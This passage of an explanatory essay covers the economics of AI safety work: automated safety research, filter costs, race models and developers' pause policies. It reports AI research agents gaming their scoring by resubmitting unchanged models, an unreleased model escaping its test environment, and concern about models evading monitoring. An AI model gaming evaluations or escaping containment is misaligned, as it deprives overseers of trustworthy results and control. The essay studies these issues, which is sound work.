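4. Receive a score from a separate system, share the result and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, with little damage to general abilities. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours on an idea for reducing one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

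An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960, plus the chips for training and scoring, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck improved it somewhat.

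In an experiment closer to a real product, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The early version had already received some safety training, and the test covered only those ten failures.

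The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

### Choosing what to research

This approach depends on a score that shows whether a method worked. Much safety research has no such score, including work on dangers from models that don't exist yet, so someone has to judge which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can make this judgment, using 92 pairs of research proposals for which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

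With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a model that is good at other work isn't necessarily good at this. But a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and thought the models also had too few resources. The researchers' judgement was also unreliable at first, with an estimated agreement of 53% before they discussed the proposals. Afterwards, agreement reached 68% among those who felt confident.

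Poor judgement matters little when experiments are cheap. Suppose one proposal in every pair would succeed and the other would fail. Experts who choose correctly 77% of the time get 77 successes from 100 projects. A developer that relies on the best model needs about 128 projects to get the same number. The 28 extra projects cost $28,000 if each costs $1,000, as in the study of AI agents, but $280 million if each uses $10 million of compute.

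This calculation also assumes that the developer can tell afterwards which projects succeeded. If it cannot, spending more produces more results, but the developer does not know which to trust. A larger budget can therefore quickly expand work on measurable failures, which partly reduces the concern about a shortage of researchers. For dangers that are hard to measure, the developer should fund better tests and experts' time before it funds large numbers of AI agents.

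### Diminishing returns and lost usefulness

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers lowered the success rate of automated attacks by about 82 percentage points, to 4.4%, so further improvement could lower it by at most another 4.4 points. Blocking those remaining attacks may still matter a lot, because the people who get past a good filter are likely to be the most skilled and determined. New models with more dangerous abilities can also make further protection more valuable.

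Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how quickly returns can fall. Once it knew of four incidents, the company ran a scan about 3,400 times as large as its first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan included a closer review of 9.2 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The result gave the company better grounds for thinking it had found the worst cases, but another scan of the same transcripts would probably add little.

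Some safety measures also make a product less useful. At a billion conversations a week, a filter that refuses an extra 0.38% would affect 3.8 million of them, while one that refuses an extra 0.05% would affect 500,000. If all of these conversations were harmless and each refusal cost the user $1, replacing the first filter with the second would save users about $170 million a year, even if the second stopped no more attacks.

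Anthropic deliberately accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says this will continue "out of an abundance of caution", because the model is better at hacking than earlier ones. The company reduces the effect on legitimate users by offering the same model in two forms. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing useful security or medical research can apply for Mythos. Checking applicants takes staff time, but it lets vaccine researchers, for example, work without filters designed for the general public.

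### Why nobody reports harm prevented per dollar

None of these results measures how much harm a dollar of safety spending prevented, which the formula for the best budget requires. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that current safety evaluations mostly use fixed tests, outside raters and simulated attacks. They want researchers to measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools that person already has. The laboratory trial with beginners in biology measured this, but such trials are slow and expensive, and they still don't show how many people would try to cause harm.

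Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. Perhaps 990 come from testers, students and curious people, and nine come from people who would have failed anyway. The person who sent the last one might have succeeded, but might also switch to an open-weight model. The developer cannot find out whether the filter prevented one disaster or none.

The cost of safety work is also uncertain, because developers keep their budgets confidential and one project often serves both safety and capability. A developer also has little commercial reason to publish a figure that might show its safety work to be poor value, or so cheap that critics would ask why it didn't do more.

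For frequent harms, a developer could measure both the benefit and the cost of safety work now. It could give a less flattering version of its chatbot to a random half of one million volunteers, compare the two groups' loneliness after three months, and publish the result with the cost of the extra training. No such experiment is possible for rare disasters, and removing a weapons filter from half the users to see what happened would be wrong. Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published. If they also reported the staff time and compute each measure required, outsiders could at least see which measures reduce dangerous abilities most efficiently.

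## Whether competition excuses spending less

A developer that knows a safety measure works may still leave it out because paying for it would let a rival get ahead. Developers often argue that this is good for the public too, because if a careful company slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the careless one will control the world's most capable model.

The argument can be right. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of building the next major model first. If it does, the chance of a disaster is 2%. If its careless rival gets there first, the chance is 5%. The total risk is:

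0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%

Extra safety work would halve the careful developer's own risk to 1%, but the delay would cut its chance of coming first to 60%. The total risk would then be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, which is still 2.6%. If the delay cut the developer's chance of coming first below 60%, the public would be safer without the extra work.

Any developer can make this argument, but they cannot all be right that their rivals are more careless. If the rival's risk is really 3%, the total is 2.2% without the extra work and 1.8% with it, so the careful developer should have slowed down. A company that exaggerates its rivals' faults will cut safety work when it shouldn't, and so will rivals that reason the same way.

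### A race between two companies

Companies that would all prefer a careful industry can still end up in a careless one. Suppose two companies compete for $10 billion of profit a year. They split it evenly if they are equally fast, but a company that cuts safety while its rival does not releases its models sooner and takes $8 billion. Each company that cuts safety also causes expected losses of $1 billion to itself, $1 billion to its rival (a scandal at one developer frightens the other's customers) and $4 billion to the public.

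| | Company A's profit | Company B's profit | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| Only A cuts safety | $7 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Only B cuts safety | $1 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| Both cut safety | $3 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |

If developer B is careful, developer A earns $7 billion by cutting safety and $5 billion by being careful. If B cuts safety, A earns $3 billion by cutting it too and $1 billion by being careful. Cutting safety therefore earns A an extra $2 billion whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both cut safety and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

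Liability changes the choice if it costs a careless company more than $2 billion. If A had to pay for all $4 billion of the harm it causes the public, cutting safety would earn it $3 billion against a careful rival and lose it $1 billion against a careless one. A would do better by being careful in both cases. But if A expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, or $0.8 billion, it would still cut safety.

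An agreement to be careful does not help if nobody can check it, because each company still gains $2 billion a year by cheating. With good checks, the agreement can last even without fines. Suppose A stops being careful as soon as it catches B cheating. If that takes a year, B gains $2 billion, then loses $2 billion in every later year. If an auditor catches B after a month, B gains only about $170 million before the losses start. But retaliation won't deter a company that expects a one-year lead to decide the contest, because the losses would come too late to matter.

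### When closer rivals mean less safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

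If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead over the next team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leading team took any more precautions than this, the next team would gain by cutting its own enough to overtake. When enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.4 and 80% with a lead of 0.1. When enmity is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, those chances rise to 60% and 90%.

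Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The second finding weakens the case for asking developers to disclose more, but later work by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure usually reduces risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners almost guarantees winning. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model has a single winner and a single decision, so it fits a race to superintelligence better than the yearly competition for chatbot subscribers.

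Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a weaker one still has some chance. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster, and all of them pay for it. Each developer's safety is the odds that it does not cause one:

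safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here A is a constant, α sets how quickly safety improves with safety work, and θ sets how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. Performance grows with the compute devoted to it raised to the power β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 10% chance of causing a disaster quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. The risk falls to about 7% if θ is 0.5 but rises to about 14% if θ is 1.5, even though safety's share of compute stays the same. This is why Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only when θ is greater than α ÷ β. The higher price makes developers buy less compute, and when θ is above that threshold, safety gains more from the lower performance than it loses from the reduced safety work.

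They also asked what happens when one developer gets cheaper compute. If stronger systems are much harder to make safe, helping a weaker developer catch up increases the danger, because close rivals move compute from safety to performance. If performance and safety hardly conflict, close rivals can both stay safe. In either case, a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because that developer can win easily and still do plenty of safety work.

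These results give limited support to the argument that a careful developer must stay ahead. In the model, cheaper compute for one developer usually reduces the total risk if that developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases it if the developer is only somewhat more serious. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for chosen values, so it indicates the direction of these effects but not their size in the real industry.

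### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave the competition argument a much larger place in its official policy in February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, with some exceptions. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen the rule in an extreme emergency, if a bad actor was scaling up recklessly. Version 2 said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause. The stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it "could result in a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how the company's promises now depend on its competitors:

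- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control.
- If its competitors have strong safeguards, it will at least match them.
- If a close competitor has weaker safeguards, Anthropic promises nothing specific. Mowshowitz considers this the most likely situation.

The new policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its competitors already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thinks it helps that a report cannot block a release, because its writers then have less reason to play down what they find.

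Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and that a company can always convince itself when enough depends on it. He also objects that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stay able to pause. That objection matters even if Anthropic is right about competition, because a company that had made no preparations would struggle to join its rivals if they agreed to pause tomorrow.

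On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter.

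Anthropic's position may be consistent, because a company can believe both that a race is dangerous and that it would make the race worse by dropping out alone. The charge of inconsistency would be much stronger if Anthropic had turned down a workable agreement to slow down, or had cut safety work that hardly affected its speed.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index called the changes at all four companies "moving the goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, so its reviewers' wording is unsurprising, but readers can check the changes by comparing the old and new policies.

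In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on competitors. Under its revised policy, the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Once several companies have clauses like this, one such release could lead all of them to loosen their requirements.

### Whether a careful leader pulls rivals up

Supporters of Anthropic's strategy hope instead for a race to the top, in which rivals copy the leader's precautions. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies at the time. Britain asked leading developers to set out theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish theirs at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

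A clearer example came in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well successive OpenAI models predict text, which developers rarely share. Two weeks later Anthropic's chief science officer published the equivalent figures, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) described as "responding in kind". Public comparison may also help. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in its survey at first, but that five of the nine answered the latest one.

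Publishing a graph or answering a survey costs little. Developers have copied one another's disclosures and written policies, but four of them weakened the commitment that could have cost them most, which was to stop when a model became too dangerous. A careful leader can probably get rivals to adopt cheap precautions but has much less influence over expensive ones.

### Proposals to slow down together

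Many people inside these companies want a way out of the race. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the AI Futures Project). They did not ask any company to stop alone.

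In September, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in an essay that also committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment. Anthropic then gave staff from METR access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

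Competition makes this checking harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. An agreement could work on that basis only if rivals trusted the evaluator without seeing the evidence. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people already doubt the evaluators' independence because of their close ties to the industry.

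OpenAI began arguing for a slower race at about the same time. In September, Pachocki said that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting that month (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

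Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without those details, the proposal does not change the payoffs in the two-company example.

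OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this makes scores per token misleading. If two models predict a text equally well, with a total error of 1,400 units, one that splits it into 1,400 tokens has an error of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 2,000 has an error of 0.7. Pachocki expects major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, so a limit there would nearly stop the second model's developer and leave the first model's developer plenty of room. Measuring the error per character of an agreed text would fix this.

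凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes three harder problems that Kaplan raised in a reply on December 4. One is that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, so a limit based on prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o3 scored 149.

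Developers could also worsen a model's prediction score with almost no effort and without making the model less capable. They might shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

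These objections are about what to measure, and both companies say they want limits. Getting every leading developer to agree may be harder, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* argues. In the United States, competitors that agreed to slow their products could break antitrust law unless the government approved the agreement. Mills reports that President Trump has repeated that he will not slow AI down.

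### How much ground caution costs

Much safety work hardly slows a developer down. Anthropic's latest weapons filter adds less than 1% to the compute needed to answer users, and properly cutting a test off from the internet causes only a brief delay. Even a large increase in safety research may cause little delay. Gan estimates a delay of about three days per percentage point of compute. By that estimate, Anthropic could double its safety research by taking another 4.4% of its compute from capability research, and lose about 13 days. Competition is a poor excuse for leaving out work like this, but a stronger argument against delaying a release by three months or pausing with no end date.

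Whether a developer loses its lead by delaying depends on how close its competitors are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro almost matched Claude Opus 5.5 at coding a month after Anthropic released Opus, but it was further behind the best closed models overall. A 13-day delay would use up only part of a lead of one to three months, while a six-month pause could lose all of it.

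The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. A pause would therefore shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. Even a short lead can be useful for defence. PHP's developers needed 71 days to prepare their emergency fixes, so delaying the release of a model that finds such flaws by three months could allow enough time to repair some of the worst ones.

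Developers have rarely slowed down for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. The delay did not prevent a race, and because of it Anthropic probably lost its best chance to have the most popular chatbot. But Anthropic remained one of the leading developers.

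In August 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It has not quantified that cost, and demand for its existing models was so high that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. But a pause in training mostly affects later models, so the full competitive effect may not be visible yet.

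Developers can also recover from being well behind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, compares AI companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, but Anthropic has since taken the lead. Nothing suggests that caution caused its late start, but a company that can make up a delay of about a year in one of the most important advances in AI can probably survive a few weeks of extra testing.
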